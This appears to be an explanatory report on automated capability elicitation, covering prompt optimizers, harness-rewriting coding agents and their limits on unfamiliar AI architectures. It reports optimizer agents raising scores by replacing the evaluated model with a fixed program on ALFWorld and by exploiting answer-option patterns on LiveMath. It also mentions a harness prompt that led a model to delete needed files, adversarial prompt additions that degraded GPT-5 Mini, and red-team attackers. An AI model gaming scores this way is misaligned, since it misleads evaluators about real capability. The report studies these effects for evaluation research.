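# Using AI optimizers to find the capabilities of an unfamiliar kind of AI system

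## What capability elicitation is, and why a new kind of AI would make it harder

Capability elicitation means drawing out what an AI system can do. Evaluators change the system's inputs, its settings, the software around it or its internal numbers, then test it again so that the result doesn't depend on one way of asking. The practice developed around large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and many of its methods involve finding better wording for the inputs. It is an open question whether those methods, or AI programs that search for new ones, would also work on a system with a quite different design.

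A student's exam result can depend on how the questions are asked. A girl who has just moved from Poland to Portugal might fail a mathematics exam in Portuguese, then solve most of the same problems a week later when her teacher gives them to her in Polish, with scrap paper. Her mathematical ability would be the same both times, but the first mark would mostly measure her Portuguese. A school that had only that mark would put her in the wrong class.

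With language models, much smaller changes can have a similar effect. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, cites a 2023 finding that prompt formatting alone changed the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 points. It also cites the AI company Anthropic's observation that relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before an answer, can change accuracy by about five points. The 76-point figure comes from models far weaker than today's, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect now.

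### Capabilities, targets and optimizers

If scores move this easily, "capability" has to mean more than a score on one test. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, gives a formal definition. Take a model M, a range of questions Q, a range of prompts P, and a metric m that assigns a number to the model's behaviour on question q under prompt p. The capability is present if

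$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \geq \tau$$

that is, if average performance stays clearly above a baseline τ, and if small rewordings do not destroy it. The paper then separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs) can bring out, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only through training.

An evaluator who is looking for danger needs something other than an average. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand leads a model to write a working cyberattack. The average over prompts hardly moves, but an attacker has to find only that one prompt. The quantity of interest is then the best score over everything a user could change:

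$$s^{*} = \max_{x \in X} s(x)$$

Here X is the search space, meaning all the changes that the search may make, and s(x) is the score after change x. Any single test gives a lower bound on s\*. A genuine success shows that the ability is there, while a failure shows only that this attempt did not reach it. (Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* reserves the word "elicitation" for procedures that give an upper bound, which is much harder to supply.)

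The target is the system under test. The optimizer is the program or AI that runs the search. It proposes a change, gets a score and tries again. What it can change depends on its access to the target. With black-box access, it can send inputs and receive outputs, like any customer of an online service. With weight access, it can also inspect and alter the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. One way to alter them is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. The model runs inside a harness, which consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that calls the model. The model and its harness together are called an agent.

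Changes to the harness can make it hard to tell whether an ability was drawn out of the model or added to it. In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) had coding agents improve a small model's performance on several benchmarks, including a text game of household chores. The average score on the game rose from 0.578 to 0.998. But in almost every run, the coding agent had replaced the model's choices with an ordinary program, and the finished player never called the model, so the score was no longer evidence about the model. An ability that the search adds in this way is an installed ability.

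Another common measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once, so a task that it solves 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of being solved within 50 attempts. Pass@k is the right measure when an attacker can retry easily and recognise a success. It is misleading on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing among four options reaches 94% in ten attempts.

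### Why evaluators need elicitation, and how people do it now

Companies and governments test models for abilities such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and they tie safeguards to the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI companies. It says such policies should require protection to reach a matching level when an indicator of risk reaches its threshold. Under such a rule, weak elicitation is itself a safety failure, because when evaluators miss an ability, the indicator stays low and nobody adds the protection. Someone more patient than the evaluators can then find the ability later.

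METR (2024), an independent evaluator of AI models, wrote early guidelines on how much elicitation effort is enough. At a minimum, the model should have been fine-tuned to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. It should also be able to reason in writing before it answers, run commands on a computer and see the results, and keep track of tasks too long for its memory. METR called its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation using this method.

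The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since turned its own practice into a checklist. Its Science of Evaluations team published a summary on 16 July 2025, after two months of standardising how the institute's groups run elicitation experiments. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to plan or to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, using a program to lead the model through rounds of revision, and having copies of the model criticise one another. According to research that AISI cites, elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

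Much of the checklist is ordinary experimental discipline. Researchers set a baseline, decide in advance on the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test material out of the data they tune on. They report failures as well as successes, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The rest is craftsmanship, such as finding and fixing gross failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly, and trying known prompting techniques until none that might help is left. AISI treats the more intuitive and creative parts as evolving norms and has a working group to look after them. AISI also matches the effort to the threat, since criminals differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can pay for.

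AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly across models and tasks. It is describing today's models, which closely resemble one another. If methods transfer poorly even between these models, there is little reason to expect them to work on a system built on different principles.

### What would make an architecture unfamiliar

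An unfamiliar architecture here means a design whose inputs, internal computation or training differ so much from those of today's language models that existing know-how may not apply. Each kind of difference causes different problems.

A new kind of AI may not take written instructions. For example, an evaluator can't type a request to a system that turns sensor data into motor commands, or one molecule into another. The evaluator first has to work out what input would count as a request, and then how to tell whether the system has fulfilled it.

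A new kind of AI might accept and produce text like current models but compute differently inside. For example, it might run its layers in a loop, with the number of passes controlled by a setting that no prompt can change. An evaluator who varied only the prompts would then explore a small part of the search space. Existing techniques may also stop helping. Reasoning in writing helps current models partly because each written step gives them more computation, and a system that does this work internally might gain nothing from it.

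New training methods can make test results go out of date. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the current sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. It emphasizes the freeze, which keeps the weights fixed so that people use the same model that evaluators tested. If a system keeps learning after release, it can have an ability a month later that even a skilled evaluator could not have found during the test, because the ability did not exist yet. New training methods might also omit the instruction-following stage that METR's minimum assumes.

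Company policies help little with such cases. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their policies focus on categories fixed in advance, such as cyberattacks and weapons. Such categories are probably least reliable for a system whose strengths are still unknown.

### The proposed remedy, and the worry about language

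One answer is to let AI learn how to elicit capabilities from each new target, instead of relying on human skill. Options include automated prompt search, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) such as GPT-Red, and coding agents that design and run their own experiments. Search is appealing because it doesn't require a theory of the target. A program that makes changes and keeps those that raise the score can in principle work on anything that accepts an input and returns an output.

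The results of Tsui and colleagues lend this some support. Their coding agents, with no guidance beyond the task, beat the strongest published method of the same kind on all five benchmarks and at every budget. Adding a written guide to the optimization task or prescribing a way of working did not consistently improve the results, so human advice on how to search seemed unnecessary in that setting.

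Lun Wang, a researcher who left Google DeepMind, has come close to proposing the remedy. In remarks quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that the field is much worse at evaluating the models it is about to build than the ones it has, especially if those future models enter a new regime of capability, and that "we need self-evolving evaluations". The closest thing to a working version is Automated Capability Discovery, which Lu, Hu and Clune describe in *Automated Capability Discovery via Model Self-Exploration*. One model, acting as scientist, invents tasks to find out what another model, the subject, can do. According to *Beyond Benchmarking*, an earlier abstract of the project, the aim was to remove the manual part of evaluation entirely.

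These proposals are meant for new models, and it is less clear that they extend to new kinds of model. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), the full paper on the method, prompts the scientist model to write up its results as an expert in assessing large language models. An optimizer of this sort shares a language and much of its training text with its target. Its success might come from search in general or from what it shares with the target. Nobody appears to have published this objection in full or tested the remedy on a wholly unfamiliar architecture, so the case on either side has to be assembled from work done for other purposes.

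The worry is easier to test once we define "language interface", or dependence on words, precisely. The term can mean any of three things.

1. The target accepts words. Without this, an optimizer that writes prompts has nothing to write.
2. People or programs can read the target's behaviour in words. *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (2025) relies on this: an evaluator agent reads the target's written reasoning, uses it to compose harder questions aimed at the target's weaknesses, and passes them to a second model that checks their validity, difficulty and novelty. If the target left no written reasoning, the evaluator would have only right and wrong answers to go on.
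3. The optimizer's ideas come from text about similar systems or tasks. Afkanpour, Dige and colleagues (2025) used the knowledge inside leading models to divide mathematics into 433 capabilities and write 11,800 test tasks, and they measured coverage against the skills that Wikipedia lists, reaching 94%. For a system whose abilities match no subject that people have written about, neither the source of ideas nor the yardstick would exist.

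A system can have some of these three features without the others. An image generator accepts words but produces pictures. A Go program neither accepts nor produces words, but an optimizer could take ideas from the large literature on Go programs.

### What any search needs

A search needs a search space, a source of candidate ideas, a score and a budget, whatever system it targets. In Tsui and colleagues' experiments, the search space was everything in the target agent that the optimizer could edit, including prompts, code, tools and settings. A leading language model that could read the training examples supplied the ideas. The score was accuracy on those examples, and the budget was $5, $10 or $25.

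Runs with a 25-dollar budget scored only 0.03 higher on average than runs with a 5-dollar budget, and the optimizers typically tested their edits only a handful of times before stopping. A blind search would achieve little in so few trials. The optimizers probably began with good guesses, because their training had already taught them how people build software around language models.

If a fraction f of the search space reveals an ability, n random tries all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. With f at one in a million, a hundred thousand tries still miss about 90% of the time. Good ideas make each of the optimizer's tries more likely to succeed, and a score that gives partial credit helps it choose what to try next. Tsui and colleagues acknowledge that labelled examples and a single automatic score made their problem much easier than many real ones. On an unfamiliar system, an optimizer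 could lack both good ideas and a score with partial credit, and more tries would do little to make up for either.

Some searches don't use prompts. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) presents a program for examining systems that act step by step, such as robots. The program tries to learn the conditions under which each capability works and the effects it has. It queries the system through a simulator, and each response rules out some of the possible descriptions, ideally until one is left. The system does not need access to a model of its own behaviour. In the simplest case, where each of ten elementary facts can be required, excluded or irrelevant in the conditions and effects of five capabilities, there are 3^100 possible descriptions. To make the search manageable, the program settles the role of one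 fact in the conditions or effects of one capability at a time.

The program cannot invent the elementary facts. It works from a fixed vocabulary of statements about the world, such as "the gripper holds the cup", so no description it considers can include an effect that this vocabulary cannot express.

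## Automatic prompt optimizers and the source of their best ideas

An automatic prompt optimizer is a program that searches for the wording that gets the best results from a language model. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it needs only black-box access. These programs are a good first test of the proposed remedy because they automate what evaluators do by hand, and because their inventors published the winning prompts. Anyone can read those prompts and consider whether their ideas came from the search or from people.

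Let D be a set of tasks, each made up of a question q and a right answer a. The target M responds to q under a prompt p, and f scores the response, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimizer looks for

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a) \sim D}\,[\,f(M(p, q),\, a)\,]$$

The expectation is the score s(x) from the previous section, but here the search may change only the prompt. The optimizer can only estimate it, by trying each prompt on a sample of tasks. A search that compares hundreds of prompts will favour some that were merely lucky on the sample, so researchers retest the winner on tasks that the search didn't use.

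### Three ways to search

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced the Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. It has three steps.

1. Generate. A language model sees a few questions with their right answers and guesses what instruction could have produced them. By default it makes 50 guesses.
2. Score. The target answers sample questions under each candidate instruction. APE drops weak candidates early and spends more questions on the promising ones.
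3. Resample. A language model writes variations on the best candidates, and the scoring starts again.

With OpenAI's InstructGPT, APE matched or beat human-written instructions on all 24 tasks in a set of simple language exercises. Resampling added so little that Zhou and colleagues left it out of the default version. Nearly all the value came from the instructions the model proposed first, and larger models proposed better ones.

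*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which uses the results of earlier prompts to write new ones. It shows a language model the 20 best prompts so far, listed from worst to best with their scores, along with three sample questions. The model writes eight new prompts, and OPRO tests them on the target and adds the results to the list. This repeats for up to 200 steps.

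Repetition did help here. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, the starting prompt "Let's solve the problem." scored 60.8%. When the optimizer model wrote 50 alternatives at once, none beat it. After five steps with feedback, OPRO had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. Some results were partly luck, though. On another group of tasks, prompts often scored 5 to 20 points higher during the search than on fresh questions.

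Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *GEPA* that a score alone leaves out most of what an optimizer could learn from a run. GEPA keeps a trace of each run, including the target's inputs, written reasoning, tool use and output. A feedback function adds the score and, where possible, written comments, such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet requirements. A language model reads all of this, looks for the part of the prompt responsible for the errors and rewrites it.

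### One round of GEPA on an invented task

Suppose a bicycle repair shop wants a model to read customers' messages and return the date each customer will collect their bicycle. The search has already produced prompts A, B and C and tried them on five validation messages. This round will add prompt D.

| Prompt | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Message 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
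| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D (new) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

GEPA first chooses a prompt to improve. It excludes C because A does at least as well on every message and better on message 3. It keeps B, which has the same average as C, because only B solves message 4. GEPA then picks between A and B at random, weighting each by the number of messages on which it has or shares the top score. The weights are four for A and three for B, and both counts include message 5, where they tie because no prompt solves it. Suppose GEPA picks B, which reads: "Work out when the customer will collect the bicycle. Answer as year-month-day."

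The target now runs with B on three training messages, all sent on Monday 2 March 2026, and B scores one out of three. For "I'll pick it up on Friday", the target correctly outputs 6 March. For "Please finish it by the 9th, I can come the day after", it outputs 9 March, and the feedback function returns the comment that the 9th is the repair deadline. For "My wife will drop it off tomorrow and I'll fetch it two days later", it outputs 4 March, and the comment is that the two days start at the drop-off.

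The rewriting model receives B, the three messages, the target's reasoning, the scores and the comments. It writes prompt D: "A message may mention a drop-off, a repair deadline and a collection. List each with its date, counting 'later' and 'after' from the event they refer to. Return only the collection date, as year-month-day." The target reruns the same three messages with D and gets them all right. Because the score rose, GEPA adds D to the pool and gives it a row in the table. GEPA stops considering B because D scores at least as well on every message, but it still considers A because D fails on message 2. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score.

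The rewriting model used the comment to identify the 9th as a deadline, which it could not have inferred from a score of one in three. Somebody had to write the function that produces such comments.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks, including mathematics, multi-step question answering and instruction following. It raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9. A reinforcement learning method that changed the model's weights reached 48.9 using 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. The reinforcement learning method did better than GEPA on competition mathematics. GEPA's gain on four of the benchmarks was about half as large when the researchers replaced its selection rule and always rewrote the prompt with the best average score.

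### Who thought of "step by step"

People came up with the best-known idea in prompting, which is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put "Let's think step by step" at the start of InstructGPT's answers, and its accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. They had compared 16 phrases by hand. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" did slightly worse than no phrase at all. Reynolds and McDonell had come close in a 2021 paper, the source of one of the 16 phrases, which was about splitting the problem into steps. Kojima and colleagues left how to create better phrases automatically as an open question.

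APE took up that question within six months, but its search started from the human answer. Zhou and colleagues had InstructGPT solve problems using the phrase from Kojima's team and kept the correct solutions. They then searched for a prompt beginning with "Let's" that made those solutions as likely as possible. This setup favors new wordings of the old idea and gives the search almost no way to find a different one. The winning prompt began "Let's work this out in a step by step way".

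The table gives the percentage accuracy on GSM8K at each stage. These figures are out of date because today's leading models reason at length without any such phrase.

| Prompt | InstructGPT | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added phrase | 10.4 | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" (people) | 40.7 | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| APE's rewording | 43.0 | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| OPRO's best phrase for that model | not tested | 80.2 | 68.5 |

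On InstructGPT, the human phrase accounts for 30.3 of the 32.6 points gained, and APE's rewording accounts for the other 2.3. OPRO added more than APE did, and its best phrase for PaLM 2-L, a Google model, was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

OPRO's result is better evidence for search than APE's, because the run started from "Let's solve the problem." and nobody had supplied the step-by-step phrase. Most of the top prompts that Yang and colleagues list don't contain that phrase, and "Break this down." scored 79.9%. But breaking a problem down is common textbook advice, and the optimizer model was trained on human text, so the search probably picked out a human idea that the model had already learned.

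Other optimizers use human ideas more explicitly. *Reflective Prompt* (Zhuravlev, Khairullin et al., 2025) describes Promptbreeder, whose designers gave it a set of "thinking styles", including "Let's think step by step".

Even when the idea behind a prompt was good, it was hard to predict how well a particular wording would work. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but a sentence that combined the two scored only 49.4%. No theory of good instructions would have predicted that, so trial and error was worthwhile even when it contributed no new idea.

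### Prompts that no person would write

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, ran a search with much less human guidance. They trained a small network to build prompts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rewarding it according to how well the target performed with each prompt. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 3 × 10^23 five-token prompts, far too many to try them all. The reward helped by giving partial credit. For each example, it measured the gap between the target's probability for the right label and its highest probability for a wrong one, so a near miss scored higher than a bad miss.

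Deng and colleagues' automatic search found prompts that averaged 75.8% on seven text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable, while prompts written by people averaged 68.6%. Many of the prompts it found were gibberish. One prompt for turning negative sentences into positive ones was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When they restricted the search to fluent prompts, the score for how well the rewritten sentences kept their original content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. So a search over words can work well without producing prompts that a person would write.

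It is unclear how far this extends, because the targets were small models that predate instruction-following, and most of the tasks required choosing one label from a handful. Nobody has shown that gibberish can bring out something as complex as multi-step reasoning. The network also benefited from some existing knowledge of language, because it was a small trainable layer inside a frozen language model.

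Readable prompts can have equally unexpected effects on newer models. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score and used it to search for harmless additions that would make GPT-5 Mini perform worse. It inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins between the instructions. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of the answer.

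### What the rewriting model needs to see

Yang and colleagues showed OPRO's optimizer model the questions that the target had got wrong. The optimizer did no better than with random questions, and they concluded that it could not work out the cause of the errors from the errors alone. GEPA's success two years later suggests that stronger models, or fuller traces and comments, had made it possible to find the cause.

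*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing the evidence shown to the rewriter, using the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, as both target and rewriter. Showing only failures gave the largest average gain across five datasets, 8.0 points. The gain was 1.4 points when the rewriter saw no examples and the search did not pre-test its proposals on a few questions.

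Most of the failures-only method's average gain came from one mathematics dataset, where it raised accuracy from 34.0% to 67.7%. Without that dataset, its average gain would be about 1.5 points. On graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell by 3.1 points. No method was best on every dataset, and each ran only once per dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

Another method is more informative for an unfamiliar target. The rewriter again received no examples, only the current prompt and a description of the task, but the search tested each proposal on three questions and considered only those that raised the score. This gained about 4.5 points on average, over half of the best method's gain and slightly more than when the rewriter received an ordinary mixture of successes and failures. However, the rewriter had already learned what a good prompt for a language model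 looks like.

Checking works only if the scores can tell good prompts from bad ones. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, worked out when they can. Suppose that N prompts have true success rates r₁ to r_N on one question, with mean r̄, and that the target answers M times under each. The expected variance of the measured scores is

$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{r_n(1-r_n)}{M} \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(r_n-\bar r)^2$$

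The left-hand term is the variation due to chance, since the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The right-hand term is the real difference between prompts, which the optimizer needs to detect. For example, one prompt might succeed 50% of the time and another 60%. With two answers per prompt, the chance term is 0.061 and the real difference is 0.0025, so the variation in scores is almost entirely noise. With 100 answers per prompt, the chance term falls to 0.0012, half the real difference.

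This explains why prompt optimization helps on some tasks and not on others. Gao and colleagues found large differences between prompts on an instruction-following benchmark, where both GEPA and a reinforcement learning search improved the scores. On competition mathematics the differences were small and neither search helped. Adding more mathematics questions made the problem worse, because different prompts did better on different questions and these differences cancelled out. They then trained on only the two questions that best separated the prompts, and the resulting prompt also helped on other reasoning benchmarks.

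### Whether optimized prompts carry over to other models

Evaluators could reuse the prompts they found if the best prompt for one model also worked on the next, but the early evidence was discouraging. Zhou and colleagues optimized APE's rewording for InstructGPT, where it beat the human phrase by 2.3 points. On PaLM 2-L, it scored 13 points below the human phrase, and even below "Let's solve the problem."

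In newer results, optimized prompts transfer better between models. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company. The prompts raised its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Gao and colleagues also found that prompts trained on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved the performance of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

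The content of the prompts probably explains much of the difference. A GEPA prompt can contain a page of advice about the task. For example, a prompt for a system that answers questions by searching documents twice says that the second search should look for the missing facts, not rephrase the question. That advice applies to any model. The transferred prompts gained 27.7 points on this benchmark but only 3.3 and 1.1 on the two mathematics benchmarks, where there was less to explain about the task. A short trigger phrase contains no such advice, and its effect depends more on how a particular model responds to it.

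RLPrompt complicates this account. Its gibberish prompts contained no advice a person could recognise, yet they kept much of their effect when Deng and colleagues moved them between RoBERTa and GPT-2, which were trained on text in different ways. Prompts found on small models often worked as well or better on larger ones, but prompts found on large models lost much of their effect on smaller ones. The models seem to have responded to odd strings of tokens in some common way that people don't.

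All these transfers were between language models trained on large amounts of human text. They give evaluators a reason to try old prompts on the next model of that kind, but they are weak evidence about whether those prompts would work on a system trained differently.

Prompt optimizers may depend less on a stronger model than they used to. Liang, Bei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that existing methods generally use a more capable model to improve a weaker one, which would be a problem for evaluators whose target is the most capable model available. But Qwen3-8B wrote the transferred GEPA prompts for itself, and Zhou and Cheng also used a single model as both optimizer and target.

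### What would remain if the target took no words

If the target instead turns sensor readings into motor commands, the formula still applies, with p standing for any input or setting that the evaluator can vary. GEPA's method of choosing what to improve next would still work, because it needs only a table of scores. The condition that Gao and colleagues derived would also hold, so the search would make no progress if no change to the input moved the score by more than chance does.

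APE's opening step would fail, because there would be no instruction to guess. GEPA would lose the target's written reasoning. It could keep some of the comments, since a person or a program can describe in words what a robot arm did wrong, but the rewriting model would then have to turn "the grip was too loose" into a change in a stream of numbers. RLPrompt would need the fewest changes. It requires a list of possible input symbols and a reward with partial credit, although without a language model inside it the network would probably need many more tries. (Video generators, whose results also depend on wording, lose less, because they still accept prompts.)

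A language model could still run the search if someone wrote the problem as text. Yang and colleagues tested this on two numerical problems. In one, the optimizer model had to find the slope and intercept of a line from a list of earlier guesses and their errors. The researchers hid the formula because the model could often have used it to calculate the answer. GPT-4 needed about 17 different guesses when the answer was near the starting points and about 116 when it was far away.

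The other problem was to find the shortest route through a set of cities. With 10 cities, all three models tested found the best route every time. With 50, none of them ever did. GPT-4's routes were 11% too long on average, slightly worse than those from a simple textbook rule, and the other two models' routes were more than twice as long as the best one. Today's models would do much better, partly because they can write and run a route-finding program. But like the models of 2023, they would have the advantage of starting with a problem that researchers had already reduced to a short list of numbers and a score. With an unfamiliar system, finding that list could be most of the work.

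## Coding agents that rebuild the software around a model

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run programs. Prompt optimizers change text that their designers picked out in advance, while a coding agent can change the whole harness, which controls what documents the model sees, what it remembers between steps, when it may try again and what happens to its answers. This is closer to what evaluators do by hand. It also makes the search less dependent on language in one respect, because code can send numbers to a motor as easily as sentences to a chatbot.

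The larger search space also gives the optimizer more ways to raise a score without eliciting any capability from the model, so a better score needs more careful checking than when the optimizer changes only prompts.

### How Meta-Harness works

Engineers usually improve a harness by reading failed runs and adjusting the code. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave this job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each round has four steps.

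1. Read. The agent looks through a folder that holds every earlier harness, with its code, its scores and the traces of its runs.
2. Propose. The agent works out why earlier versions failed and writes a new harness as a Python program.
3. Test. A separate program runs the new harness on a set of search tasks and scores it.
4. Store. The new code, scores and traces go into the folder, and the next round begins.

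A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. The target's weights stay fixed throughout.

The agent chooses which files to read, and in the most demanding setting it opened a median of 82 per round, with about equal shares of earlier code and traces. To see whether the traces mattered, Lee and colleagues also ran the search without them on a group of classification tasks, such as predicting criminal charges from case descriptions.

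| What the agent could see | Median accuracy of its harnesses (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

These figures suggest what would happen with an unfamiliar target. If its traces were long columns of numbers that the agent couldn't interpret, the agent would have little more than code and scores to work from, and would probably find much weaker harnesses.

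The log of one search shows how the agent used the traces. The tasks came from TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, and the agent started from a strong harness built by people, which scored 64.4%. The agent's first two versions each combined a sensible bug fix with new instructions to clean up afterwards, and they scored only 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third round, the agent noticed that both versions shared the new instructions and concluded that these had led the model to delete files it still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept the fixes, and this version scored 63.3%. Three more changes also did worse than the starting harness. The best version up to that point came in the seventh round, when the agent left the existing code alone and added a single command that lists the files, programming languages and memory available. The model sees this list before it starts.

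With Claude Opus 4.6 as the target, the final harness solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% on the public leaderboard for the human-built harness it started from. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so the 1.7-point lead is weak evidence that the new harness is better in general. The log is more informative than the score because it records an AI isolating a cause and finding a useful rule of thumb by experiment.

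Some of the harnesses also worked on other models. One harness for olympiad mathematics, which chooses solved problems to show the model, raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models. The search had used only one of those models.

People still supplied the starting harnesses, picked tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement, and wrote the scoring program. They also wrote instructions that told the agent where to find things and what it must not change. Lee and colleagues found that improving these instructions helped the search more than adding rounds did, and they recommend a few short trial runs just to debug the instructions.

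### What coding agents achieved without guidance

Tsui and colleagues found that written guides on how to search made no consistent difference, which seems to conflict with the other results on instructions. But even their unguided agents received a page of instructions that gave the command that produces a score, the location of the labelled examples, the budget, and the parts of the program that had to keep working. Together, the two sets of results suggest that current agents need people to set up the problem but need little advice on how to solve it.

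VeRO, a set of tools for agents that improve other agents, provides similar evidence. Tsui and colleagues report that giving Claude Code VeRO's evaluation tools and its library of design patterns changed the average score by only 0.02. The strength of the optimizer may matter more. They also describe an experiment in which a leading model that designed its own improvement loop matched or beat GEPA and another published optimizer, while a mid-range model did not. A newer benchmark, HarnessOpt-Bench, compares leading models as optimizers by giving each one a starting harness and a fixed number of evaluations.

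In Tsui and colleagues' own experiments, the target was GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model. The optimizers were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, running in three commercial coding tools. Among the things they could edit was the target's "skill", a folder of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent consults when it needs to. The five benchmarks were:

- SpreadsheetBench: editing Excel workbooks by writing Python code
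- OfficeQA: finding figures in Treasury bulletins and answering numerical questions
- SearchQA: answering questions from messy web-search snippets
- ALFWorld: doing household chores in a text game
- LiveMath: choosing among five answers to questions about theorems

The table gives the share of test tasks that each version got right. Trace2Skill, TextGrad, GEPA and SkillOpt are published optimizers. The results in the rows up to and including SkillOpt come from the paper that introduced it, and the rest come from Tsui and colleagues.

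| Method | SpreadsheetBench | OfficeQA | SearchQA | ALFWorld | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent in the SkillOpt paper | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.759 | 0.731 | 0.147 |
| Skill written by people | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.772 | 0.567 | 0.288 |
| Skill written by a language model | 0.368 | 0.366 | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.280 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.407 | 0.209 | 0.786 | 0.828 | 0.328 |
| TextGrad | 0.382 | 0.300 | 0.775 | 0.709 | 0.272 |
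| GEPA | 0.425 | 0.453 | 0.794 | 0.813 | 0.272 |
| SkillOpt | 0.475 | 0.488 | 0.802 | 0.858 | 0.328 |
| Starting agent of Tsui and colleagues | 0.277 | 0.322 | 0.764 | 0.578 | 0.261 |
| Unguided coding agents | 0.694 | 0.539 | 0.824 | 0.998 | 0.649 |
| Coding agents with a written guide | 0.667 | 0.545 | 0.819 | 0.947 | 0.656 |

The two starting agents used the same model but scored differently, so comparisons between the two sources are only approximate, but the unguided agents did clearly better than skills written by people. On ALFWorld, the human-written skill made the target perform worse.

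On three of the benchmarks, the agents made the sort of edits an engineer would make. For spreadsheets, most of them added a step that retries when the code crashes. For OfficeQA, they cleaned up the answer format and called the model more often, and for SearchQA, they reordered the snippets. A typical solution changed two or three files and a couple of hundred lines. The model still did the main part of each task after these edits, so the higher scores are some evidence of what it can do with better support.

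### When a program replaces the model

ALFWorld and LiveMath are different. In ALFWorld, the player reads a description of a room and types commands to find, clean, heat or move objects. Almost every unguided optimizer installed an ability in this game by replacing the model with an ordinary program that chose the commands by fixed rules. In the runs with a 10-dollar budget, the average model bill for the final test was $0.00. The score therefore doesn't depend on how well GPT-5.4 Mini can play the game.

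The optimizers hadn't broken any rule. Their instructions were to raise the score at little extra cost per run, and a program that calls no model is accurate and almost free. The instructions specified a fixed model for the final test but didn't require that model to make the decisions. An evaluator would have to add that condition and specify which decisions it covers, since every harness makes some decisions for its model.

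Other runs hint at what the model could do. When Tsui and colleagues told the optimizer to divide the work between two subagents, only about half of the finished agents dropped the model, yet the average score was 0.971. Since no agent can score above 1, those that kept the model must have averaged at least about 0.94. But code may have made most of the choices in those agents too.

On LiveMath, most optimizers found patterns in how the answer options were constructed. Their finished agents used these patterns to answer some questions without doing any mathematics and called the model only for the rest. These agents scored well above the few that called the model for every question. Guessing among the five options would score 0.2 on average, and the starting agents scored 0.147 and 0.261, so their scores showed little mathematical ability.

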